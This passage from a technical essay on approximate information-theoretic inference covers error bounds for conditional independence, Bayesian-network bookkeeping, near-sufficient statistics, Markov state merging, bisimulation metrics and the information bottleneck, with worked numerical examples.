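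Kenig and Suciu generalise this. For any δ > 0, however small, there is a finite λ such that

error in the conclusion ≤ λ · (sum of the errors in the premises) + δ · H(all variables)

The result that inferences hold "in the limit" is much weaker than a bound by a finite multiple. The theorem does not give the size of λ, which may grow rapidly as δ shrinks. In a system with 1,000 bits of total entropy, δ must be 0.00001 to keep the extra term at 0.01 bits. The theorem also requires the exact inference to be valid for limits of achievable entropies as well as for the entropies of actual distributions, a condition that the paper's summary omits. The paper leaves open whether a similar bound exists without that condition.

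### A line and a parabola

Some facts about actual distributions do fail for those limits. In 1997 Zhang and Yeung proved that if I(A;B) and I(A;B|C) are both exactly zero, then

I(C;D) ≤ I(C;D|A) + I(C;D|B)

Kaced and Romashchenko (2012) tested this with a geometric example in *On the Non-robustness of Essentially Conditional Information Inequalities*. C is a random non-vertical line in a plane whose coordinates are whole numbers modulo an odd prime q. A and B are points picked independently on C, so they coincide with probability 1/q. D is a random parabola that meets C at A and B, or touches C at that point if they coincide.

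The two points are independent given the line but slightly dependent without it, because they sometimes coincide, and I(A;B) = (log₂ q)/q. The mutual information between the line and the parabola is almost one bit, I(C;D) = 1 − 1/q, because a line and a parabola drawn separately would meet only about half the time and these always meet. But given either point, the line and the parabola are certain to meet, so the line gives no further information about the parabola. Both terms on the right of the inequality are therefore zero.

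With q = 1009, one condition is off by 0.0099 bits and the other holds exactly, but the inequality fails by 0.999 bits. Larger primes q reduce that error towards zero and bring the inequality's violation closer to 1 bit.

The variables' total entropy is about 5 log₂ q bits and grows with q, but Kaced and Romashchenko show that this growth does not explain the failure. They fix q, take many independent copies of the whole system, and compress the copies of A until they are almost independent of the copies of B. They then scale all the entropies back down. Both conditions now approach zero while the total entropy stays bounded, and for large q the inequality still fails by nearly a bit, although it holds for every distribution that meets its conditions exactly.

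Kaced and Romashchenko (2012), in *Conditional Information Inequalities for Entropic and Almost Entropic Points*, call an inequality "essentially conditional" if adding fixed multiples of the errors in its conditions can't make it hold for all distributions. Some of these inequalities also hold for limits of entropies, and those degrade gradually, as in the four-variable family. Others break down, as Zhang and Yeung's does. For at least one, it is unknown which of these happens.

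Such breakdowns seem to be rare in practice. Kaced and Romashchenko knew of no practical use of the fragile inequalities. In every secret-sharing application they knew of, the conditional inequalities followed from unconditional ones, which have finite multiples. Intersection is the greater practical danger because people use it whenever they read separators off a Markov network.

### Errors in Bayesian networks

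Bayesian networks behave much better. List the variables in an order in which parents come before their children. A network then makes one basic assumption for each variable, that its parents screen it off from everything else earlier in the list. By the chain rule, the errors in these assumptions add up to

D(P ‖ Π P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ))

which is the KL divergence from the true distribution to the network's version of it. Wentworth and Lorell use this as the error of a diagram, and their proofs about shared concepts consist largely of turning some diagrams into others while keeping track of the error.

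One of their rules is factorization transfer: if a distribution Q satisfies a diagram exactly, and D(P‖Q) ≤ ε, then P satisfies the diagram with an error of at most ε. The proof is the earlier one for the nearest model with exact screening-off, extended to a whole network:

D(P‖Q) − D(P ‖ Π P(xᵢ | parents)) = Σ E[ D( P(xᵢ | parents) ‖ Q(xᵢ | parents) ) ]

where E is the average over the values of the parents. The right side is never negative, so replacing Q's factors with P's own never increases the error.

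The bookkeeping rule is that if every distribution that exactly satisfies diagram G₁ also exactly satisfies G₂, then P's error on G₂ is at most its error on G₁. The proof takes Q to be the network built from P on G₁. Q satisfies G₁ exactly by construction, so it also satisfies G₂ exactly, and the bound follows from factorization transfer.

The same reasoning applies to independences read off a Bayesian network by d-separation. A set C d-separates A from B if it blocks every path between them. A path is blocked if it passes through a member of C where its two arrows do not collide, or through a collision where neither the variable nor any of its descendants is in C. Kenig (2021), in *Approximate implication with d-separation*, gave the first error guarantee for this method. The leftover dependence I(A;B|C) is at most the sum of the errors in the network's basic independence assumptions, and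 Kenig later showed that some networks reach this bound.

For actual distributions, the proof is short. The network's version of P satisfies the independence exactly. Dropping all variables other than A, B and C cannot increase the KL divergence from P to this version, and I(A;B|C) is the smallest divergence from P to any distribution in which C exactly screens off A from B. So I(A;B|C) is at most the KL divergence from P to the network's version.

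Even when the multiple is 1, so that the error in a conclusion is at most the sum of the errors in the assumptions, errors can add up in a large network. Suppose a model of a year's weather assumes that each day depends only on the day before. This holds trivially for the first two days, and each of the other 363 assumptions leaves 0.001 bits of dependence on earlier days. The model implies that the weather on 1 July screens off the first half of the year from the second, but the dependence that remains between the two halves can be as much as 0.363 bits.

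### Combining diagrams

Wentworth and Lorell's "Frankenstein rule" combines several diagrams over the same variables, provided some ordering of the variables puts parents before children in all of them. The new diagram takes each variable's incoming arrows from any one of the originals, and its error is at most the sum of their errors. This bound holds because the chain rule splits each original diagram's error into one non-negative term per variable, and the new diagram uses only one of the available terms for each variable. Adding only the chosen terms gives a tighter bound.

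An earlier online post, *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets*, has further rules of this kind. One joins a model of a control system to a model of its environment along the sensors and actuators they share. Under some conditions on the arrows, the error of the joint model is at most the sum of the two models' errors and the dependence that remains between system and environment given the shared variables. By another rule, if each of n variables shares at most ε bits with all the others taken together, the joint distribution is within nε bits of full independence. Parity is consistent with this rule because each variable in it is independent of any single other variable but not of all the others together.

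The Frankenstein rule can fail if the diagrams don't share an ordering of the variables. Suppose X is an unrelated coin, and Y and W are the readings of the neighbouring houses' sensors. The diagrams X → W → Y and X → Y → W both hold exactly, but they order W and Y differently. Taking the arrow into W from the first and the arrow into Y from the second gives W ← X → Y. This diagram implies that the readings are independent given the coin, but they have 0.32 bits of mutual information.

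Reordering variables in a diagram can also look harmless when it is invalid. The post originally allowed any reordering within a group of variables that are all connected to each other. This rule was later marked as wrong, but it is correct if no arrows enter the group from outside. In the heating controller without sun, weather → reading → heating holds exactly. Reversing the second arrow gives weather → reading ← heating, which implies that the weather and the heating are independent, although they share 0.32 bits of mutual information.

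No finite sequence of these rules can derive intersection or the four-variable inference. The error in each rule's conclusion is at most a fixed multiple of the errors in its premises, so the same holds for any finite sequence of the rules, but no fixed multiple bounds the error for either of those two inferences.

The bounds can also be poor when a proof combines many diagrams. Wentworth and Lorell note that the error bound in their main theorem grows with the number of observations. For 1,000 rolls of a die of unknown bias, they suggest treating the first 500 rolls as one observation and the remaining 500 as another. The two blocks are still independent given the bias, and either block gives a good estimate of it, but the proof adds up errors for two observations instead of a thousand.

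## Statistics that are almost sufficient

If an agent keeps a summary instead of all its data, the number of bits lost limits how much worse its decisions can be, but does not determine the exact amount.

Let Θ be what the agent wants to know, X its data, and T a summary computed from X. T is ε-sufficient if

I(Θ;X|T) ≤ ε

Because the summary T comes from X alone, the chain rule gives I(Θ;X) = I(Θ;T) + I(Θ;X|T). The last term, the dependence between Θ and X that remains given T, is exactly the information about Θ that T loses.

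Suppose a weather sensor is equally likely to be sound (wrong in 10% of readings) or faulty (wrong in 40%), and a technician checks it ten times. The number of errors is a sufficient statistic and carries 0.589 bits about the sensor's condition. If the technician records only whether there were three or more errors, the record carries 0.484 bits. It loses 0.105 bits (0.073 nats), so it is ε-sufficient with ε equal to that loss.

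### The cost of deciding from a summary

Suppose the loss from a decision always lies between 0 and L. If T is ε-sufficient, with ε in nats, then the best decisions based on T cost on average at most

L√(ε/2)

more than the best decisions based on X. The proof lets the agent replace the missing data with random data:

1. The agent sees T = t and draws a substitute X′ from P(x|t).
2. It takes the action that would be best if X′ were the real data.
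3. Θ, T and X′ have the joint distribution P(t) · P(θ|t) · P(x|t). As before, the KL divergence from the truth to this model is the leftover dependence, which is at most ε.
4. By Pinsker's inequality, the two distributions are within √(ε/2) in total variation, so the expected loss differs by at most L times that.

A real agent does not need to draw anything, because choosing the best action for each t directly is at least as good.

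For ε = 0.02 the limit is 0.1L, and some problems reach it. If half of all days are cold, a reading that is right 60% of the time carries 0.0201 nats of information about whether a day is cold. Someone who guesses once a day and loses L for each wrong guess loses an average of 0.4L per day with the reading and 0.5L without it, a difference of 0.1L.

If keeping a faulty sensor costs €100 and replacing a sound one costs €10, using the technician's note instead of the full count adds €1.44 to the expected loss, far below the limit of €19. With the full count, the technician should keep the sensor only after zero errors, for an expected loss of €3.56. With the note, the technician should replace the sensor every time, for an expected loss of €5. If the two mistakes were equally expensive, using the note would add no loss, because the best decision would then change at exactly three errors.

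The bound guarantees little when L is huge. For example, if a flood costs €10 million, a €50,000 precaution prevents the damage, and a perfect flood warning sounds on 0.29% of days, then the warning carries just under 0.02 nats, and the bound allows ignoring it to cost up to €1 million a day. The actual cost is nearly €29,000 a day, because the precaution is too expensive to take every day but well worth its price when a flood is coming.

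This bound has several versions. *Bounds on the Excess Minimum Risk via Generalized Information Divergence Measures* (2025) derives bounds from other divergences. *On Convergence of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Feature Transformations* (2020) uses Pinsker's inequality to bound how much a transformation of the data can raise the error rate of the best possible classifier. Some losses, such as squared error, have no maximum. *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning* (2020) covers a number of these under conditions that make very large losses rare.

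### Why exact summaries are rare

Most families of distributions have no exact summary of fixed size. Suppose n independent observations come from one distribution with an unknown parameter θ. Suppose also that the range of possible observations does not depend on θ, and that the densities are smooth. The Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem states that if a continuous statistic with a fixed number of components is sufficient however large n is, then the distributions form an exponential family:

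p(x|θ) = h(x) · exp(η(θ) · s(x) − A(θ))

In such a family, the sum of s(x) over the observations is sufficient. *Generalized Fisher-Darmois-Koopman-Pitman Theorem and Rao-Blackwell Type Estimators for Power-Law Distributions* (2022) lists the Bernoulli, binomial, Poisson and normal distributions as examples.

The theorem fails when the range of the observations may depend on θ, as *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) shows with the uniform distribution. If observations are uniform between 0 and θ, the largest one is sufficient for any n, although this is not an exponential family. The theorem also requires the summary to be continuous, because otherwise one could interleave the digits of a thousand readings into a single number and use that as the summary.

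*Summary Statistics in Approximate Bayesian Computation* (2015) states that, outside exponential families, the dimension of any sufficient statistic grows with the sample size. For example, if 1,000 readings have errors that follow a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, one can discard only the order in which they were taken without losing information.

A statistic that is only approximately sufficient can still be a very good summary. In a large sample, the median of the Cauchy readings estimates θ as precisely as the best estimator would with 81% as many readings. If θ could initially lie anywhere in a wide range, the median is ε-sufficient with ε of about 0.15 bits, and ε does not grow with n. The maximum-likelihood estimate, the value of θ that makes the data most probable, is also a single number, but it loses only as much information as two and a half readings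 contain. *A New Look at the Classical Estimation Problem* (2026) attributes this kind of loss to the curvature of the family, which is zero for exponential families.

When no formula is available, a computer can search for the summary T with the highest I(Θ;T). Chen and colleagues proposed that this summary is a sufficient statistic. *Unifying Summary Statistic Selection for Approximate Bayesian Computation* (2022) replies that whether sufficient statistics exist depends on the likelihood, not on how the data are compressed. Outside exponential families, the summary found by the search only minimises the expected KL divergence from the full posterior to the summary's posterior. That divergence equals I(Θ;X|T), so the search finds the smallest achievable ε, which may be far from zero.

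Accepting a small error can also save memory when an exact summary does exist. An error count from a million checks takes about 20 bits to store. But chance alone moves the count by hundreds, so its last digits say almost nothing about the error rate. *Minimum Rates of Approximate Sufficient Statistics* (2016) shows that about half as many bits are enough for a nearly sufficient summary. (The information bottleneck treats this trade between size and relevance in general.)

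### Worst-case loss

The decision bound averages over one prior distribution for Θ, whereas a sufficient statistic, according to *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, must preserve the mutual information under every prior. An ε-sufficient summary can therefore do badly at values of Θ with low prior probability. When θ is the true value, the resampling proof limits the extra loss to L√(ε/(2π)), where π is the prior probability of θ. With ε = 0.02, this limit is 0.14L for π = 0.5 but rises to L for π = 0.01.

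Experiments can be compared without a prior. An experiment here is a family of distributions, one for each θ. Mariucci (2016), in *Le Cam theory on the comparison of statistical models*, gives the example of a physicist who wants to know the half-life of carbon-14 and can either count the decays in two hours or measure how long a million decays take. Under David Blackwell's criterion from the 1950s, experiment A is more informative than B if, for every bounded loss and every decision rule based on B, there is a rule based on A whose expected loss is no higher at any θ.

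Many pairs of experiments are not comparable in this way. Suppose sensor A always reads "cold" on cold days but also on 20% of mild days, while sensor B always reads "mild" on mild days but also on 20% of cold days. A "mild" reading from A proves that the day is mild, which no reading from B can do, and a "cold" reading from B proves that the day is cold, which no reading from A can do.

Lucien Le Cam replaced the yes-or-no comparison with a number, the deficiency of A relative to B:

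δ(A,B) = min over K of max over θ of TV(K(A_θ), B_θ)

K is any random procedure that turns A's data into an imitation of B's without using θ. One such procedure passes on every "mild" from A and passes on "cold" with probability 2/3. The imitation then reads "cold" on 66.7% of cold days, compared with 80% for B, and on 13.3% of mild days, when B never does. No other procedure has a smaller maximum error, so the deficiency is 0.133. By Le Cam's theorem, for any decision rule that uses B, there is one that uses A and has an expected loss at most 0.133L higher, whatever the weather. The constant 0.133 is the smallest that works for every bounded loss.

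If A is a summary T and B is the full data X, then δ(T,X) measures what the summary loses in the worst case. The deficiency in the other direction is zero, because anyone with the data can compute the summary. Mariucci lists three common readings of "sufficient": a random procedure can rebuild the data from the statistic, the statistic and the data give the same posterior for every prior, and every decision problem can be solved as well with the statistic as with the data. These readings are equivalent for exact sufficiency in ordinary cases, but an approximate summary can have a small average loss and a large deficiency.

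Exact deficiencies are hard to calculate, so statisticians mostly prove upper bounds. Mariucci reports one for n observations sorted into m categories, where no category is more than R times as probable as another. The distance between the experiment of observing the category counts and that of observing normal variables with the same means and covariances is at most C·m·ln(m)/√n, where C depends only on R. For fixed m, this distance goes to zero as n grows.

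### Merging the states of a process

An agent that acts over time can summarise its history by its belief state, the probability of each hidden state given everything observed so far. This summary is exactly sufficient, like the controller's running probability of cold weather. The agent updates it by applying the transition probabilities and then Bayes' rule. But a belief state over twenty hidden yes-or-no variables has more than a million entries, so agents often need a smaller summary.

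One way to shrink the problem is to merge states, but this usually destroys the Markov property, by which the present state screens off the future from the past. Consider weather that is frosty, chilly or mild:

| Today | Frosty tomorrow | Chilly tomorrow | Mild tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frosty | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Chilly | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Mild | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

If we merge "frosty" and "chilly" into "cold", the label no longer screens off tomorrow from the day before yesterday. The first cold day after a mild one must be chilly, so the next day is mild with probability 40%. After two cold days in a row the probability is 25%, and after three it is 22%.

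A partition is (strongly) lumpable if all states within a block have the same total probability of moving to each other block. The merged chain is then Markov whatever the starting distribution. Here, frosty and chilly days would need exactly the same chance of being followed by a mild day. If both chances were 25%, the two could be merged and the chain would stay Markov, but changing only one of them in the tenth decimal place would break lumpability.

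A small difference between merged states violates the definition of sufficiency but may cause only a small error in predictions. Suppose the chance of mild weather the next day is 26% after a chilly day and 24% after a frosty one, and the merged chain uses 25% for both. Each step then adds at most one percentage point of error to the forecast probability of mild weather. Existing error shrinks to 35% of its size at each step, because the merged chain's chance of mild weather is 0.6 after a mild day and 0.25 otherwise, a difference of 0.35. The total error therefore stays below 1/(1 − 0.35), or about 1.5 percentage points, however long the forecast.

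If a chain does not shrink earlier errors, the errors of k steps can add up. *Finding the Smallest Possible Exact Aggregation of a Markov Chain* (2025) gives general bounds on the error after k steps. According to *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains* (2024), few earlier papers had studied this subject. *Approximate lumpability for Markovian agent-based models using local symmetries* (2018) expands the merged chain back to the original states and measures the error as a KL divergence per step.

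### Bisimulation and distances between states

In a Markov decision process, an agent chooses an action at each step, receives a reward, and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. Two states are bisimilar if every action has the same reward in both and the same probability of leading to each class of bisimilar states. Merging bisimilar states preserves the best achievable value exactly.

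This condition is as brittle as lumpability. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012) gives an example with four states, s, t, u and v, and one action. Only v can have a reward. If that reward is zero, all four states are bisimilar. If it is positive, however small, s and t are bisimilar only if their probabilities of leading to v are exactly equal. Ferns and colleagues point out that these probabilities usually come from experiments or estimates.

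They replace the equivalence with a distance:

d(s,s′) = max over actions of [ c_R · (difference in reward) + c_T · (transport cost between the next-state distributions) ]

The transport cost, also called the Kantorovich metric, is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other, where d(i,j) is the distance from state i to state j. Because d appears on both sides of the formula, it is computed by setting all distances to zero and applying the formula repeatedly until they converge. States at distance zero are exactly the bisimilar ones, and small changes in the probabilities change the distance only slightly.

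Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, c_R + c_T is at most 1, and the agent discounts rewards by a factor γ for each step of delay. If γ ≤ c_T, the optimal values of two states differ by at most d/c_R.

Suppose state v gives a reward of 1 at every step and state u gives 0, with γ = c_T = 0.9 and c_R = 0.1. If s and t differ by 0.001 in their probability of leading to v, and otherwise lead to u, the distance between them is 0.0009. Their values, on a scale from 0 to 10, differ by 0.009, which is the most the bound allows.

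An agent can then merge all states within ε of a chosen central state. The value of each merged state is within 2ε/(c_R(1 − γ)) of the values of its members, which is 200ε in this example. In experiments on a five-by-five grid, Ferns and colleagues found that a sharper version of this bound was much closer to the actual errors. They also tried a distance based on total variation, which was 100 to 10,000 times faster to compute, but for large γ it jumped from merging nothing to merging everything. Total variation treats moving probability to a nearly identical state the same as moving it to a very different one.

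*Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (2012) extends the method to continuous states. Finding the distances there takes a lot of computation, and *Approximate Policy Iteration with Bisimulation Metrics* (2022) argues that practical use needs fast approximations.

### Beliefs that lose their errors

An agent can simplify its belief instead of merging states. Someone who monitors traffic might store a separate distribution for each car and treat the cars as independent. *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes* (Boyen and Koller, 2013) analysed such factored beliefs. The parts of the system soon become correlated under the true belief, so after every update the agent must replace the updated belief with a product of separate beliefs. If the belief was accurate before the replacement, the error introduced is the dependence between the parts under that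 belief.

Whether such errors accumulate depends on how quickly the process erases differences between starting points. Boyen and Koller define the mixing rate as

μ = min over pairs of states i, i′ of Σⱼ min( P(j|i), P(j|i′) )

This is the overlap that the next-state distributions are guaranteed to have, whatever the two starting states. They proved that one transition multiplies the KL divergence between any two beliefs by at most 1 − μ. Observations do not increase the expected divergence between the true belief and the approximate one. If each simplification adds at most ε, the expected divergence at any time is therefore at most

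ε + (1 − μ)ε + (1 − μ)²ε + … ≤ ε/μ

The theorem assumes a process with finitely many states, transition probabilities that do not change over time, a correct model of them, and μ above zero. The error ε is the amount by which the simplification increases the divergence from the true belief. An agent usually does not know the true belief, but it can use the largest fall in any state's log-probability under the simplification as an upper bound on ε.

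If each day's weather matches the previous day's with probability 0.8, then μ = 0.4. An error of 0.001 nats a day leads to an expected divergence of at most 0.0025 nats, even after a century. By Pinsker's inequality, the expected error in any probability is then at most 3.5 percentage points. If the weather matched with probability 0.999, μ would be 0.002, and the same daily error would raise these limits to 0.5 nats and 50 percentage points. If a process is deterministic and no two states lead to the same next state, μ = 0 and the theorem gives no limit.

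Large systems are difficult because the mixing rate of the whole can be tiny even if every part mixes fast. Suppose twenty towns have independent weather, which changes in each town with probability 0.1 a day. Each town has a mixing rate of 0.2, but the rate for all twenty is at most about 0.0001. Boyen and Koller show that the rate of 0.2 still applies to the whole system if the approximate belief treats the towns as independent, even if the true belief does not.

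When parts interact, the guaranteed rate falls to (μ/r)^q, where each part depends on at most r parts and influences at most q, counting itself in both. If each town depended on and influenced only itself and one neighbour, and each still had a mixing rate of 0.2, the guaranteed rate would fall to 0.01. The accumulated error could then reach 100ε instead of 5ε. Smaller parts usually mix faster, but putting strongly correlated variables in separate parts increases the error from each simplification.

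The guarantee applies to the expected error, so the belief can be far off after a very unlikely series of observations. The process then shrinks even a large error at the same rate, if the divergence is finite.

### Memories for acting

A factored belief still requires a model of the hidden states, which an agent in an unfamiliar environment may not have. *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) starts with the information state, a function of the history that can serve as the agent's memory. For any action, the information state is enough to predict the next reward and its own next value. An agent that plans with it does as well as one that plans with the whole history.

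Information states can be much smaller than belief states. For a machine that wears out between inspections, the information state can consist of just the machine's condition at the last inspection and the time since then. An information state also does not have to predict everything the agent will observe. The agent can ignore any part of the environment that changes at random and never affects the rewards or the rest of the environment.

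Subramanian and colleagues call a memory approximate if, for every history and every action, the expected reward that it implies is within ε of the true one and the distribution that it implies for its own next value is within δ of the true one. They allow several measures of distance. In terms of total variation, an agent that plans optimally with this memory loses at most

2(ε + γ · δ · S) / (1 − γ)

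compared with the best use of the full history. S is the gap between the highest and lowest values that the approximate model gives to any memory state. The bound assumes that rewards lie in a finite range and that the model's rules do not change over time. If the rewards span a range of width R, then S is at most R/(1 − γ), so the error δ can grow by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)².

Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let both errors be 0.001. With γ = 0.9, the maximum total reward is 10 and the loss is at most 0.2. With γ = 0.99, the maximum is 100 and the bound on the loss is 20. With γ = 0.999, the bound is 2,000, which is uninformative because the maximum total reward is 1,000.

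The requirement must hold for every history, so a small average leftover dependence does not establish it. The average can be small even when the requirement fails on rare histories, as in the rare-flag example, and it can change when the agent starts to act differently.

The squared factor reflects errors that can actually occur. Suppose an agent receives 1 per step forever, but its model includes a 0.001 chance per step of falling into a state with no reward and no way out. With γ = 0.99, the true value is 100 and the model's value is 91. This difference exactly equals the general limit on value error, which is half the limit on the loss from planning. If the agent in the model could recover after a single step without reward, the same 0.001 error would change the value by only 0.1.

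Errors in predicting the next state therefore compound when one step can have lasting consequences, and mostly wash out when the process recovers. Suppose that, in the approximate model, the next-state distributions from any two memory states overlap by at least μ, whatever the actions. Then S is at most R/μ, and the loss per step, averaged with the discount weights, is at most

2(ε + δR/μ)

for every γ. With μ = 0.4 and both errors at 0.001, that is 0.007 per step on a scale from 0 to 1, however far ahead the agent plans.

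## The information bottleneck

A sufficient summary can be larger than necessary, since the full data are always sufficient. The minimal sufficient statistic is the smallest summary that loses no information about the target. It merges two data values exactly when they give the same probabilities for the target. This rule is as brittle as lumpability, because even a tiny difference in those probabilities prevents a merge.

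Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, relaxed it. Let X now be the data, Y the target and T the summary. They allow the summary to be random, with probabilities p(t|x), and to lose some information about the target. The best summary minimises

I(X;T) − β · I(T;Y)

The first term is the number of bits that the summary keeps about the data, and I(T;Y) is the number it keeps about the target. The parameter β sets the trade-off between the two. With β = 3, keeping one more bit about the target justifies keeping up to three more bits about the data.

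One can also write the objective in terms of leftover dependence. The information that T keeps about the target and the information it loses, I(X;Y|T), add up to a fixed total, so the best summary also minimises

I(X;T) + β · I(X;Y|T)

The last term is the ε of an ε-sufficient summary, so β is the penalty for each bit by which T falls short of sufficiency.

### The heating controller as a bottleneck

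In the controller without sun, let X be the reading, Y the weather and T the heating, which differs from the reading on 10% of days. The heating carries 0.531 bits about the reading. The reading carries 0.531 bits about the weather, but the heating keeps only 0.320 of them, so summarizing the reading by the heating loses 0.211 bits about the weather.

The unreliable relay turns out to be an optimal summary for β = 1.81. In this symmetric problem the best T always copies X with some probability of a flip, and β determines that probability:

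| β | Flip probability | Bits about the reading | Bits about the weather | Bits about the weather lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.56 or less | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.531 |
| 1.6 | 0.292 | 0.129 | 0.082 | 0.449 |
| 1.81 | 0.1 | 0.531 | 0.320 | 0.211 |
| 2 | 0.054 | 0.697 | 0.407 | 0.124 |
| 3 | 0.0058 | 0.949 | 0.517 | 0.014 |
| 5 | 0.00015 | 0.998 | 0.531 | 0.0004 |

Up to β = 1.5625, the best summary is empty. Above that, the information it contains grows quickly with β, but the flip probability is positive for every finite β, so the summary becomes exactly sufficient only in the limit as β goes to infinity.

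The same limit holds in general if T can take enough values. The minimal sufficient statistic loses no information about the target, so its score in the second form of the objective is its size, S bits. The best summary must score at least as well, so it loses at most S/β bits about the target and keeps at most S bits about the data. As β grows, the loss goes to zero and the summary approaches a minimal sufficient statistic. Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000), in *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases*, connect the method to two other ways of finding relevant variables, one from computational mechanics and one from the philosopher Wesley Salmon.

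### The equations and the algorithm

Tishby and colleagues proved that an optimal summary satisfies three equations:

p(t|x) = p(t) / Z(x,β) · exp( −β · D( p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t) ) )

p(t) = Σₓ p(x) · p(t|x)

p(y|t) = Σₓ p(y|x) · p(x|t)

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and D is the KL divergence in nats. The first equation assigns each data value x mostly to summary values t that give similar predictions about Y. KL divergence follows from the objective, so nobody has to choose a measure of similarity in advance.

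If two data values give identical predictions, they have identical probabilities p(t|x) at every β, just as a minimal sufficient statistic would merge them. If their predictions differ even slightly, a sufficient summary must keep them separate, but the best bottleneck summary may still merge them. For example, suppose the frosty and chilly days, which had 24% and 26% chances of mild weather the next day, are equally common. The best bottleneck summary doesn't distinguish them until β reaches about 1,900.

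The equations also give an algorithm. We choose β and an initial p(t|x), calculate p(t) and p(y|t) from it, put these into the first equation to get a new p(t|x), and repeat. For the controller with β = 3 and an initial flip probability of 30%, successive rounds reduce it to 16.9%, 5.6%, 1.4%, 0.7% and 0.6%.

No step makes the objective worse, so the iterations converge, but the result can be a poor solution. *The Information Bottleneck's Ordinary Differential Equation* (2023) points out that some solutions of the equations are suboptimal. For example, an empty summary satisfies all three equations at every β, so an algorithm that starts with one never leaves it. Tishby and colleagues suggest following the solution while gradually raising β.

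The objective also gives every bit of information about the target equal value, even though one of the technician's two possible mistakes was much worse than the other. In *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Method*, Kamatsuka and Yoshida (2026) replace I(T;Y) with measures of how much the summary improves a decision, and derive a similar alternating algorithm.

### Features that enter one at a time

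Chechik, Globerson and colleagues (2005), in *Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Variables*, solved the problem for X and Y that are jointly Gaussian with several dimensions. The best summary consists of weighted sums of the variables in X, plus noise. The weights come from the eigenvectors of Σx|y Σx⁻¹, where Σx is the covariance matrix of X and Σx|y is the covariance matrix that remains once Y is known. Each eigenvector is a direction in the data, and its eigenvalue λᵢ is the share of the variance in that direction that Y leaves unexplained. A direction enters the summary when β passes

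βᵢ = 1 / (1 − λᵢ)

so a direction with λ = 0.95 enters at β = 20. The controller's threshold has the same form, since the weather leaves 36% of the variance of the reading unexplained and 1/0.64 = 1.5625.

Chechik and colleagues illustrate this with four directions whose eigenvalues are 0.1, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, which enter the summary at β = 1.11, 2, 3.33 and 10. The paper's formulas imply that every direction in the summary loses the same amount of information about Y, ½ log₂(β/(β − 1)) bits, and every omitted direction loses all of its information about Y. Together, the four directions carry 2.49 bits about Y. An agent's best summary contains two directions if it can tolerate a loss of 0.86 bits, but three if it can tolerate only 0.84 bits.

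A small change in tolerance can therefore change which features a summary contains, but the information in the summary changes continuously because each new direction enters with weight zero. At a tolerance of 0.84 bits, for example, the third direction carries only about 0.003 bits about Y.

Estimation errors can have a similar effect. Directions with eigenvalues of 0.50 and 0.51 enter the summary at β = 2 and β = 2.04. If two agents' estimates put these directions in opposite orders, their summaries would contain different features at β = 2.02, but each of those features would keep only about 0.014 bits about the data. So comparing lists of features can make two nearly equivalent summaries look quite different.

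### When the data determine the target

In many classification tasks each input has exactly one correct label, so Y is a function of X. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, showed that the method then degenerates. No summary can have more information about Y than it has about X, or more than the entropy of Y:

I(T;Y) ≤ min( I(X;T), H(Y) )

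When Y is a function of X, some summary reaches this limit at every size. The best achievable I(T;Y) rises in a straight line until it reaches H(Y), then stays flat. The best summary is the label for every β above 1 and empty for every β below 1, while at β = 1 all the points on the sloping line tie. (The paper's β is the reciprocal of this one.) Varying β therefore does not trace out the points between these extremes. Kolchinsky and colleagues fix this by squaring I(X;T), which penalizes each further bit more than the last.

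Squaring does not make the solutions meaningful. Suppose there are ten equally common labels, and a summary copies the label half the time and is blank otherwise. The summary has 1.66 bits of information about both the input and the label, so it is optimal for its size, but it does not reflect which labels are alike. The objective also gives the same score to grouping border collies with golden retrievers as to grouping them with teapots.

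The problem persists when Y is only nearly a function of X, as with real labels, which often contain a few errors. Let ε be the sum of the absolute differences between the true joint distribution and one in which X determines Y. Kolchinsky and colleagues proved that for any fixed β above 1, the best summary's information about X and its information about Y each differ from H(Y) by at most an amount of order −ε log ε. This bound goes to zero more slowly than ε, but the constants are modest. With ten equally common labels, of which 0.05% depart from the rule, ε is 0.001. At β = 2, both quantities are within 0.1 bits of H(Y), which is 3.32 bits.

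The controller behaves in the same way if its sensor is very accurate. With one wrong reading in a thousand, almost the whole trade-off takes place between β = 1.004 and β = 1.1. The best summary of the reading is empty up to the first value and keeps 0.986 of the reading's 1 bit by the second.

Kolchinsky and colleagues tested the theory on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, using a neural network whose bottleneck was a noisy layer of two units. With the original objective, they found just three kinds of solution as they varied β: an uncompressed one, one with a compact cluster for each digit, and one with everything in a single cluster. With the squared objective, they found solutions with ten, six, three and one clusters.

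One of the three-cluster solutions gave the digits 1 and 7 a cluster each and put the other eight digits in the third. Other runs with the same settings grouped the digits differently. If all digits were equally common, there would be 45 ways to single out two of them, all with the same score. So the objective may leave open which information a summary contains, even when it determines the amount.

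### Two phases of training

Each layer of a deep neural network is computed from the one before, so one can treat any layer as a summary T of the input X and track I(X;T) and I(T;Y) during training, where Y is the label. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, did this for a small network with layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 neurons. Its input was one of 4,096 12-bit patterns and carried about 0.99 bits of information about the binary label Y. The neurons used tanh, whose output levels off at −1 and 1. To estimate information, they divided this range into 30 equal bins.

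They trained the network from 50 random starting points and found two phases. During the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), the layers gained information about the label. In the second, much longer phase, the layers lost information about the input. The switch came at around epoch 350, when the random variation in weight updates from batch to batch began to outweigh the average update.

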